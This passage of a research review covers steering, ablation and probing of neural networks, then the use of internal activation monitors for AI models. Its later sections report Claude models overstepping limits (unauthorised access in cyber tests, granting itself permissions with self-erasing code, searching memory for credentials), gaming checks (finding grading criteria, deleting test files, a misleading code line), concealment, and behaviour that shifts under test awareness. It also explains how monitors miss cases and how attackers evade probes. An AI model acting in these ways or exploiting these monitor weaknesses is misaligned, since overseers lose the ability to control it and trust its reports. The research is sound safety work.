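Steering has mostly succeeded when the change needed is much the same for every prompt, such as writing in Chinese, refusing, or admitting ignorance. Correcting a medical answer requires a different change for each question. This difference would explain why steering could make models decline to answer but not answer correctly. However, the pattern comes from only a handful of studies, and truthfulness does not fit clearly into either group.

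Billa offers a more measurable criterion, based on whether a direction lines up with the model's own output. The last step of a language model converts activations into a score for every possible next token. Applying that step to an earlier layer, a technique called the logit lens, shows which token the model would produce if it stopped there. If $C$ is this conversion and $d$ is the steering direction, then approximately

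$$C(h+d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$$

Steering towards "Paris" should therefore work if $C(d)$ gives "Paris" a high score. Billa measured this alignment as the proportion of prompts for which the logit lens already gives the correct token. Across 24 simple concepts and five models, the highest proportion at any layer predicted how well steering could work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. It was easy to steer the name of a country's continent, but not whether a number is odd or even.

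A trained probe was a much worse guide to where steering would work. It was more than 93% accurate at every layer tested, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. In one demonstration, steering towards "Paris" at layer 22 made a model say that Big Ben is in the heart of Paris, while the same kind of steering at the middle layer did nothing. The logit lens's strong correlation with steering comes partly from concepts that it could not read at all and that steering did not affect. Without those concepts, the correlation was about 0.5 in two smaller models but still at least 0.84 in three others. The tests also used single-token answers, for which alignment with the output step is especially relevant.

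*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found cases that look like the reverse, where steering worked but decoding failed. The study steered models with function vectors. A function vector is the average activation after worked examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, minus the average without examples. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, adding the vector made the model perform the task even though the logit lens did not reveal the right answer at any layer. In only 3 combinations was the answer readable while steering failed. A more flexible probe found the answer in 5 of the 10.

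These results are compatible with Billa's because the two studies steered different things. Billa pushed the model towards a particular answer, whereas a function vector seems to encode an instruction to perform a task, which later layers then carry out. Function vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, well before the answer became readable with the logit lens in layers 28 to 32. The instruction may still be readable at the point of steering, even though the answer isn't. A fair comparison has to read and steer the same variable.

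Even a concept that the model does use can be hard to steer if the researcher has estimated its direction badly. Bhattarai and Alhanai's best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean difference and each trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, adds up the variances of all the activations within one class. In simulated data where they knew the true direction, this ratio closely tracked how well the mean difference recovered it (rank correlation 0.91). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern in 36 datasets. Steering worked better when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions.

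A concept can be easy to read and still have a low SNR. Suppose two classes differ by 1 unit along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.2, while activations have a standard deviation of 1 along each of 1,000 other directions. A probe along the first direction would classify 99% of examples correctly, but the SNR would be only about 0.0005. A mean difference estimated from 100 examples of each class would be mostly sampling noise. Its cosine with the true direction would be about 0.22, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Steering along that estimate could fail even if the model relied entirely on the true direction.

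The mean difference does not always steer better, either. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested conflicts between instructions, such as one asking for a bulleted list and another for a numbered one. The mean difference separated the cases best but reached only 0.156 on the study's measure of successful steering, and it introduced refusals and repetition. The average of four probes, each trained on a different conflict, reached 0.530. Averaging may have kept what the conflicts had in common and cancelled what was specific to each. Another setting's score of 0.276 was misleading because 98.3% of its outputs were repetitive loops.

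Steering can also fail for reasons unrelated to the choice of direction. Later layers may compensate for the change, or the push may produce activations the model never normally has. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, sets a stricter standard for success. It first checks whether a probe still works, without retraining, when the input is altered. It then checks whether steering changes the model's behaviour in the same way as a real change to the input. For the language axis, the second check would mean comparing a steered English reply with the model's normal reply to the same sentence written in English. If only the normal reply got Bob Dylan's prize right, the steering would have changed more than the language.

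## What interventions on neural networks can and cannot show

Silencing part of a brain can mislead because other circuits compensate, and stimulating it can mislead because the current produces activity that never occurs naturally. Versions of both problems occur in artificial networks, where researchers can study them more easily.

### Self-repair after ablation

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token's activations separately. Both add their output to a running sum, from which the model computes its scores for the next token. Researchers can measure a layer's importance in two ways. Its direct effect is what its output adds to a token's score. Its total effect is how far the score falls when they replace that output and let later layers recompute.

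*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect for most layers and prompts in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because a layer also supplies information to later layers. But when the researchers replaced a middle layer's attention output with its output on other prompts, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score, an effect known as self-repair. A later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's score, lowered it less.

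Some of it is simple arithmetic. Before computing the scores, the model divides the running sum by a measure of its size, $S$. If a part of the last layer contributes $d$ to a score of $L$, removing it gives a new score of

$$L' = \frac{S}{S'}\,(L - d)$$

where $S'$ is the new size. Suppose $L$ is 10, $d$ is 0.5 and the sum shrinks so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The score falls to 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other part has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, estimated that this effect might account for 30% of self-repair. They removed single attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) in several model families. Repair was incomplete and varied so much from word to word that they doubted it had a single mechanism.

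Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one, and that it operates before anyone removes anything. They studied four models judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a chosen dose $\lambda$, where 1 is their normal activity, −1 is their activity for the matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. The contribution of a later unit $r$ to the correct verdict was roughly

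$$E_r(\lambda) = o_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

where $o_r$ and $\gamma_r$ are constants for that unit. If $o_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −2, the unit contributes −1.5 in a normal run and +0.5 at a dose of 0. A researcher who saw only those two results might conclude that the damage had recruited the unit, when it had responded to the neurons in the same way all along. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The researchers had picked units associated with words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. The two sides of the superior colliculus may work similarly, if each inhibits the other as Nam and colleagues suggest.

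The newest estimates suggest that self-repair weakens as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". They removed attention heads that together added 0.5 to Mary's lead over John. In a model with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network made up for slightly more than the whole loss. In one with 12 billion, 0.38 of the 0.5 remained lost. One reason is that some heads normally subtract from Mary's lead, and they subtract less when the lead shrinks. These heads normally subtract about 1.1 in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model can recover less this way.

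The large model still had backups. In a similar test, the loss rose from 0.58 to 0.88 when the researchers held the responding heads at their normal output. The results cover one simple task and models far smaller than today's largest, so they don't show that ablation is reliable in a big model.

Removing one component at a time can also miss the backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked 141 attention heads in a small model by importance to see whether eight known backups would come near the top. The ranking scored 0.60 with single removals, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.94 once the three main heads were gone. Similarly, silencing rat parietal cortex biased choices in the clicks task only when the frontal area was silent too.

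### Activations the model never produces

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even in ordinary use. The correction grows with the previous layer's contribution. They suggest that this helps explain why steering often needs a very strong push, which can produce activations that no real text would.

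Weak interventions can also move activations outside their natural distribution. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Combining the first coordinate of $(1,\,0)$ with the second of $(0,\,1)$ gives $(1,\,1)$, which is 41% further from the centre than any natural point. They also tested three common methods, including mean-difference patching and reconstruction with a sparse autoencoder, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

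Ablation has the same weakness. If a neuron's activity is 4 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart, setting it to zero corresponds to a dose of −3 on Ahmad and colleagues' scale. This pushes the activity well past its value for the false statement, although the ablation was meant only to remove information.

An unnatural activation is harmless if the unnatural part has no effect on later layers. But it can also produce the expected answer by activating a pathway that the model never uses on real text. As in the brain, the effect would then reveal wiring that has no role in normal behaviour.

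Researchers can check for this by measuring side effects on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker did when they compared steering directions. They can also read the output, since incoherent or repetitive text shows that the intervention has damaged the model. An intervention that passes both checks can still give misleading results.

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that had to say whether a conclusion followed from a statement or contradicted it. The model always answered that the conclusion followed, so it missed every contradiction. Steering raised its accuracy on the contradictions to 100%. But the same steering lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% on a kind of question the model had been getting right, because the model now often answered "contradiction" there too. In psychometric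 terms, steering had mostly changed the bias, not the sensitivity. A better check for this is a task that the model already does well and that uses the same possible answers. Neutral text would not have revealed the problem, because it rarely calls for either label.

Activation patching avoids part of the problem. If researchers copy all the activations at one layer and position, the copied activations are natural on their own. They may still be unnatural in combination with the rest of the run, which comes from a different input. Copying only some coordinates also brings back the problem of the circle.

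In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) found that measuring the distance from natural activations is a poor safeguard against misleading interventions. They added hidden pathways to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt, and switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures identified those interventions with scores of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than chance. The misleading interventions were, if anything, closer to natural activity than the others.

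A test further along the network did better. Liu and Chen restricted each later neuron to the range it showed in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway drove individual neurons outside their ranges, but it was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

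In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neuron activations outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one search method on a grammar task, but the researchers had barred that method from using the directions that carry the real signal. Reliance on abnormal activations may therefore be uncommon in ordinary experiments, though the test could have missed unnatural combinations of activations that were each within their normal range.

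### Explanations from random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis did not correct for testing so many places in the salmon's brain at once, it found some whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI models has a similar problem. They replaced all the weights of BERT, a language model, with random numbers and then gave it film reviews. A probe could still tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance.

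A probe can decode sentiment from a random network because the network still responds differently to different words. The probe can learn which patterns accompany words such as "awful", and the probe rather than the network relates those patterns to sentiment.

Méloux and colleagues recommend comparing the trained model with copies that have the same architecture but random weights, and analysing all of them by the same method. If $T$ is the probe's accuracy on the trained model and $T_b$ is its accuracy on random copy $b$ out of $B$, the p-value is

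$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T\}}{B + 1}$$

where $\#$ counts the random copies that do at least as well. They used 20 copies, so the smallest possible value was 1/21, or about 0.048. A single random copy that matched the trained model would therefore put the result above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment better than guessing, but none passed this test. Only the middle layers passed for parts of speech, such as noun or verb. A third experiment tested the locations of places. The researchers randomised the layers but kept the model's trained representations of individual words. The final layers of the trained model clearly beat this baseline, which is better evidence that the layers themselves had learned something about geography.

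If the probe fails the test, its accuracy is not evidence that the model learned to represent sentiment during training, though the model may still use sentiment. Passing the test does not show that the model uses the information the probe decodes, and Méloux and colleagues call the baseline "a very low bar".

Interventions need such a baseline too. Researchers can swap activations to test whether a network's internal states match a proposed algorithm. Méloux and colleagues cite a proof that some methods of this kind can find a match even in random networks. Neuroscientists can't study a mouse with a randomly wired brain, but the International Brain Laboratory used artificial trial sequences for a similar purpose.

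### Where the comparison with brains fails

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies artificial neural networks, lists reasons why this is easier than studying brains. The first is that researchers can record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as they like. McGrath and colleagues add that researchers know a network's whole causal structure, down to individual parameters, and can make long chains of interventions quickly. Researchers can also edit networks precisely, but they usually don't know what the parameters mean.

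A network produces the same activations and scores each time it runs on the same input, so a researcher can compare runs that differ only in the intervention. But this also removes the random variation that choice probability depends on, such as a monkey making different choices about identical dots. To find activity that predicts a network's answer, researchers usually have to compare different inputs, and the probe may then detect a difference between the inputs instead of the model's decision. Some variation returns when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the text can differ between runs.

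Feedback is also less of a problem in a standard language model. While the model processes one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a decision formed in a late layer can't create the signal in an early one. It can influence early layers at later tokens, once the text the model has written becomes part of its input. Two signals can still share a source without either affecting the other.

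A network's weights stay fixed during a run, so it does not learn to manage without a missing part, as the monkeys may have done without LIP. But self-repair occurs from the first trial, so there is no early period when the full deficit is visible. To see the full deficit, researchers can hold the later components at their normal output, as Gupta and colleagues did.

Training a model further changes its weights, which can change what a signal means. Patrawala and colleagues followed the model OLMo 7B through training. Neighbouring layers showed no consistent opposition after 5% of training, but they had begun to oppose each other by 21% and did so more strongly later. The same reading might therefore reflect lasting information at one stage of training and something the next layer is about to remove at another. Such changes are not inevitable, since Ahmad and colleagues found the same opposing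 units before and after their models learned to follow instructions. Neither study followed a single probe through training, so it is unclear how often a probe's meaning changes.

### Which lessons carry over

Researchers use similar methods to study brains and artificial neural networks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes as essentially equivalent to a standard way of decoding brain scans. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that biological and artificial neural networks are similar enough for neuroscientists to test their tools on the artificial ones.

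*Much Easier Said Than Done* compared the units that probes picked out in four image-recognition networks with the units whose removal mattered, and found only a weak relationship. A unit's selectivity combined with its average activity better predicted whether removing it mattered. Tiwari and colleagues found a similar result for features in a language model.

| Lesson from brain experiments | In artificial networks |
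|---|---|
| A signal can predict a choice without affecting it | Carries over |
| Behaviour can survive the loss of a part that normally contributes | Carries over, because of self-repair |
| An intervention can work through unnatural activity | Carries over, but is easier to check |
| Training history affects which parts matter | Probably carries over |
| A choice signal may be feedback from the decision | Weakens, because feedback must pass through text already written |
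| Stimulation or a drug may affect the wrong cells | Does not apply to the edit itself, though later layers still respond |
| The animal adapts over trials, or its circuits recover over hours | Does not apply while the weights are fixed |

Some researchers doubt that better access will be enough. The essay *Trading places* in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, argues that complex systems are hard to explain with these tools, in machine learning as in neuroscience. In the worst case, the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Even the 144 attention heads of a small GPT-2 model could be removed in about $2 \times 10^{43}$ combinations. The essay also points out that researchers can change a behaviour by editing weights outside the part that earlier experiments identified as responsible for it.

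This is a strong argument against expecting a complete map of a model. It matters less for narrower questions, such as whether one signal affects one behaviour on a given kind of input, because researchers can test those with far fewer interventions.

Differences between biological and artificial networks also limit the comparison. Barrett, Morcos and Macke, in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, point out that biological networks are substantially more complex. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that only a few biological details shape the brain's algorithms, including limited energy and nonnegative firing rates. In their account, these constraints make single neurons' responses interpretable. A network without them could spread the same computation across its units in many equivalent ways, so a finding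 about single neurons may not hold for single units in a language model.

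## Using internal signals to monitor AI models

Some AI companies now read a model's activations while it works and raise an alarm when a reading passes a threshold. They want these monitors to do two jobs. An input monitor looks for something in the prompt, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. A state monitor is meant to reveal an internal state that drives the model's behaviour, such as an intention to deceive.

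Input monitors are much easier to check than state monitors. A person can read a prompt and judge whether it asks for help with an attack, so a developer can collect labelled examples and count the monitor's mistakes. Developers can't directly check whether a model intended to deceive, so they have to train a state monitor on substitute examples, such as answers from a model that was told to lie, and hope that it also detects lies the model tells without being instructed to.

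### Is a correlation enough?

On one view, a monitor only needs a correlation that holds under the conditions in which people use it. Smoke detectors work even though smoke does not cause fires. Liu's probe for correct medical answers identified the more reliable answers, even though steering could not fix the wrong ones. If a developer keeps measuring the monitor's error rates, a causal link seems to add little.

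The opposing view is that without a causal link, the correlation may not hold when conditions or training change. Suppose every lie in a probe's training data came from a model instructed to lie. The probe might learn to detect the instruction, and would then score perfectly on similar test data. But if only 5% of lies in real use followed such an instruction, the probe would catch only 5% of them. A probe that read something the model needs in order to lie would avoid this problem, because the model could not lie without changing the reading.

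The first view is mostly right for input monitors, because developers can measure the errors again whenever conditions change. They usually cannot do this for state monitors, since the cases that matter most have no labels. Causal evidence partly makes up for the missing labels, but it is not a guarantee, because a model may have several mechanisms for producing the same lie, and further training can change what a signal does.

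### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. Such requests are hard for an input monitor to identify because people who defend computer systems send very similar ones. The findings helped Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, deploy such probes in the public versions of Gemini.

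Probes are attractive mainly because they add little to the cost of running a model. They reuse activations that the model computes anyway, whereas asking a second language model to check every prompt could double that cost.

The model produces a separate list of activations for each token, so the probe has to combine many readings into one score. The simplest design averages them:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j$$

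Here $x_j$ is the list of activations for token $j$ at a middle layer, and $n$ is the number of tokens. Averaging can miss a harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose the request's 20 tokens score 5 each, all other tokens score −1, and the alarm goes off when the average is above zero. In a 100-token prompt the average is 0.2, which triggers the alarm. In a 10,000-token prompt with the same request, the average is about −0.99, so the alarm doesn't go off.

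An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most, but Kramár and colleagues found that it raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Their own designs rely on maximums. One, MultiMax, computes several scores for each token, then adds up the highest value of each score. Another takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest average.

Using the maximum has a drawback too, since harmless text has more chances to score high by accident in a longer prompt. If each separate ten-token stretch has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering the alarm, a harmless 100-token prompt triggers it 0.01% of the time and a harmless 100,000-token prompt 9.5% of the time. A false-alarm rate measured on short prompts is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on long ones.

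Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts and on conversations with several turns, then tested them on long prompts as well. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results. The new probe designs handled long prompts better, but the probes worked well across all the kinds of input only when their training data were also varied.

The researchers scored each monitor by a weighted mix of false alarms and misses, with false alarms on ordinary traffic counting most. The best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and better than the smaller 2.5 Flash Lite. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined error was lower than for either monitor alone, though the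 error bars were wide.

None of this did much to stop attackers who adapt their prompts to evade the monitor. Such attacks give the causal view some support even for input monitors, because if a probe read something the model needs to help with an attack, the attacker could not hide it without losing that help.

### When real cases are rare

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of cases that are real, $h$ the share of real cases the monitor catches, and $f$ the share of harmless cases it flags. Then

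$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose a probe catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts, and 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack. A million prompts include 100 attacks, and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless prompts, so only about 1 in 106 flagged prompts is an attack.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a developer would need to run the probe on roughly 32,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

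The scores researchers usually publish for probes can hide this problem. The truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues studied scored 0.98. If its outputs for true and false statements follow bell curves of equal width, it catches 72% of real cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only 21% at 0.01%.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose every alarm in the example goes to another classifier with the same error rates. If the two classifiers' errors are unrelated, 90 attacks and 100 harmless prompts remain, so nearly half of the final alarms are real. But a harmless prompt that triggers the probe, such as one from an engineer testing her own company's defences, may well trigger the second classifier too. If 30% of the probe's false alarms also trigger the second classifier, only 1 final alarm in 34 is real. Noise shared between neurons similarly limits how accurately a population's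 activity can be decoded.

Serious incidents can be rare among the transcripts a monitor has to check. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The scan, which read text rather than activations, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others as serious, which is one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. An earlier, smaller search had overlooked a group of transcripts that included the fourth incident, and a more accurate monitor would still miss activity it never examines.

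Developers can also accept more false alarms. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic is meanwhile trying to reduce how often its classifiers flag harmless requests.

### Suppressing the awareness of being tested

A system card is a company's published report on a new model's capabilities and safety. Several of Anthropic's cards discuss evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model treats its situation as a test. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass every test and still be dangerous, so Anthropic wants to know whether evaluation awareness is present and whether it changes behaviour.

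In February, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported an attempt to find out by suppressing the state. The researchers built four vectors from contrasting prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as being tested through a simulated conversation, and the second as having a conversation. They subtracted each vector at every layer, at about a tenth of the typical size of the activations, which was roughly the most they could use before the output became abnormal. For comparison, they did the same with vectors built from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

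Only the testing-versus-conversation vector had a sizeable effect. Suppressing it made the model mention being tested less often and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour in automated audits, in which an AI investigator puts the model through many scenarios. Most of the increase came from cooperating with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. The other three vectors had much smaller effects, although two of them came from a varied set of prompts about evaluation. No one could have predicted from the labels which vector mattered.

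Anthropic offers two explanations for the rise. The model may be more willing to help with misuse when it does not suspect a test. Or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in real use as well as in tests. Suppressing that suspicion would then have removed a useful cue instead of exposing a hidden tendency. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, and they have opposite implications for how much to trust the ordinary test results.

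Suppression did not change other behaviour. With or without it, the model almost never blackmailed anyone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Its answers to practical biology questions stayed about as accurate, so there was no sign that it had been deliberately underperforming.

These null results are less reassuring because the suppression was incomplete. Anthropic checked this in the blackmail test using an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Suppression nearly eliminated spoken mentions of being tested, but the oracle still detected unspoken awareness in a fairly high share of transcripts. This resembles a muscimol injection that leaves much of the target area active.

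The oracle-based measure may have overestimated how much awareness remained. Anthropic counted a transcript as showing awareness if the oracle's description of any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens mentioned a test. If the descriptions wrongly mentioned a test for 2% of tokens, and these errors were independent, 64% of transcripts would be counted as showing awareness even if the model was aware in none of them.

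### Reading and steering Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) goes further in using internal signals as monitors. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, then found features for concerns including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task).

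The researchers periodically sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and examined the most worrying of the rest by hand.

A threshold like this flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each feature, however rare real misbehaviour is. With 20 unrelated features, it would flag about 18% of them. It is therefore a way of choosing which transcripts to read, and it turned up some interesting cases. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files that might contain the grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead,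 and a "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" feature became active.

The researchers also used steering to see what some of these signals do. To study destructive actions, they took real coding sessions, cut them off just before the model did something like deleting files without permission, and had it continue many times from that point. In a separate session, the model lacked the credentials for a task and searched a running program's memory for them.

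| Change to the activations | Effect on behaviour | Does the effect match the label? |
|---|---|---|
| More "peaceful" or "relaxed" | Less deliberation, more destructive actions | Not in an obvious way |
| More frustration or paranoia | More deliberation, fewer destructive actions | Not in an obvious way |
| More "cautious", "analytical" or "perfectionist" | More deliberation, fewer destructive actions | Yes |
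| Less "unsafe and risky code" | Less searching for credentials; the model used ordinary means | Yes |
| More "unsafe and risky code" | Less searching for credentials; the model often refused to go on | The reverse of what the label suggests |
| Less awareness of tests or monitoring | Fewer mentions of testing, more cooperation with misuse, little change in deception | Partly |

Reading the emotion vectors and steering with them gave consistent results. Without steering, vectors for positive emotions were more active than usual before destructive actions, while vectors for negative emotions and careful personality traits were less active. But a developer who designed a monitor from the labels alone would probably have made it track anger instead of calm.

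The "unsafe and risky code" feature is a harder problem for a monitor, because both increasing and decreasing it reduced the search for credentials. In some other settings, Anthropic found that a moderate increase made misbehaviour more common and a larger one made it rarer. A single linear readout cannot produce that pattern, but two steps can:

$$P(\text{act}) = P(\text{consider})\,\big(1 - P(\text{refuse})\big)$$

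Suppose that when the feature's activity is low, the model considers the forbidden action 10% of the time and never refuses, so it acts 10% of the time. At medium activity, it considers the action 60% of the time and refuses in 10% of those cases, so it acts 54% of the time. At high activity, it considers the action 90% of the time and refuses in 80% of those cases, so it acts 18% of the time. In Anthropic's similar explanation, the feature seems to carry both the idea of the action and a sense that it is wrong, and the sense of wrongness has more influence when the feature is very active. An alarm set to go off at the highest readings could then catch mostly refusals.

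Two tools with the same purpose also disagreed about evaluation awareness. One was an activation verbalizer, Anthropic's new name for its version of the oracle. Its output and the model's own words together indicated awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in the automated audits, most of it unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In ordinary coding sessions inside the company, the verbalizer indicated unspoken awareness in 7 of about 2,700 turns. That suggests few false alarms, though everyday coding is less dramatic than the audits. The other tool was a probe made from the mean difference between prompts that mentioned a test and prompts that did not. It was noisy, and its readings correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's, so at least one of the two must often be measuring something other than evaluation awareness.

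The cases closest to an intention to deceive lack causal evidence. In one, the model was told not to use macros but used them anyway, then added an unused line to its code declaring that it had not. The verbalizer described this line as a trick aimed at an automatic checker, which the model's written reasoning never mentioned. In another case, the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify test files. The verbalizer mentioned grading at about 10% of tokens, but the researchers found no sparse-autoencoder feature for it. Anthropic did not test whether this state affected the model's actions. Verbalizers can also invent details, so the descriptions could partly be a plausible story about a suspicious line of code.

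The same card has evidence that causal links can also change. Anthropic studied early versions of Mythos Preview and found that the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training. These changes did not clearly correspond to changes in how active the features were. A steering result from one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

### Emotions or situations

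When Mythos Preview repeatedly failed at a task, the activation of a "desperation" vector rose until the model found a way to cheat, then dropped. This pattern suggests that desperation could be a useful early warning of cheating, and Peiris (2026) asks whether it would work as one in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts*.

The model may have internal states that function like emotions and drive its behavior. Or it may represent features of its situation, such as how few options remain or how likely it is to be watched. In that case, emotion vectors would capture only the part of these representations that people tend to describe in emotional terms.

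Steering with an emotion vector can change behaviour even if the vector is not the direction that drives it. Let $g$ be the direction that drives the behaviour and $e$ the emotion vector, both of length 1, and let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between them. A push of size $a$ along $e$ moves the activations by $a\rho$ along $g$. If $\rho$ is 0.4, a push of 5 along $e$ moves them by 2 along $g$, which may be enough to change behaviour. But if the model's state changes at right angles to $e$, the emotion reading stays the same. Anthropic's 171 emotion vectors can cover at most 171 dimensions, and large models have thousands, so a model's state can change without affecting any of the 171 readings.

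Peiris's strongest evidence for the situational account is that steering towards paranoia, an emotion, and steering towards perfectionism, a personality trait, both made the model more careful. That fits a shared representation of a risky situation. Peiris also points to earlier research on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which steering towards desperation increased cheating without making the text sound desperate. This is weaker evidence, because a state could affect actions without affecting tone. A case in which "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose while Mythos Preview presented an incorrect proof is also weaker evidence, because people are often pleased with a proof before they find the mistake.

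The situational account also risks explaining too much, since one can find a suitable situation for almost any pattern after seeing it. But Peiris proposes a test with a clear outcome. In one session, Mythos Preview gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have, using code that erased itself afterwards. In another, it accidentally saw the answer to its task and widened its stated margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic reported sparse-autoencoder features and verbalizer descriptions for both sessions, but no emotion readings. If the emotion readings were flat while the features for concealment were strongly active, a monitor based on emotions would have missed both incidents.

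That would answer the practical question for these two sessions, but it wouldn't show what drove the concealment. The concealment features might only accompany it, and somebody would have to suppress them and rerun the sessions to find out. Peiris also suggests checking whether features for cheating become active before the desperation vector rises. Timing is weaker evidence, because two signals with apparently different sources emerged at almost the same time in the recordings from MT and V4. In the session with the margin of error, the model also wrote out its reasoning about looking plausible, so a monitor that read the text could have caught it.

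### Later system cards

According to allthings.how, a technology website, Anthropic's later card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that suppressing evaluation awareness increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models. The effect had been small in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so a reassuring result for one model may not hold for the next. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that internal signals indicate awareness of wrongdoing while the model takes reckless actions, and that the model does not always say so when it is aware of being tested.

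In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recent disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity tests. Searches of transcripts, not readings of activations, had uncovered the four incidents described above. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

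The newest measurements are in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticizes the card, reports that 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness. The figures for earlier models were 36% (Opus 5.5), 35% (Mythos 5.1) and 32% (Opus 5). These figures are not comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counted single turns. If each turn independently had a 7.6% chance of being counted, 42% of seven-turn conversations would contain at least one counted turn.

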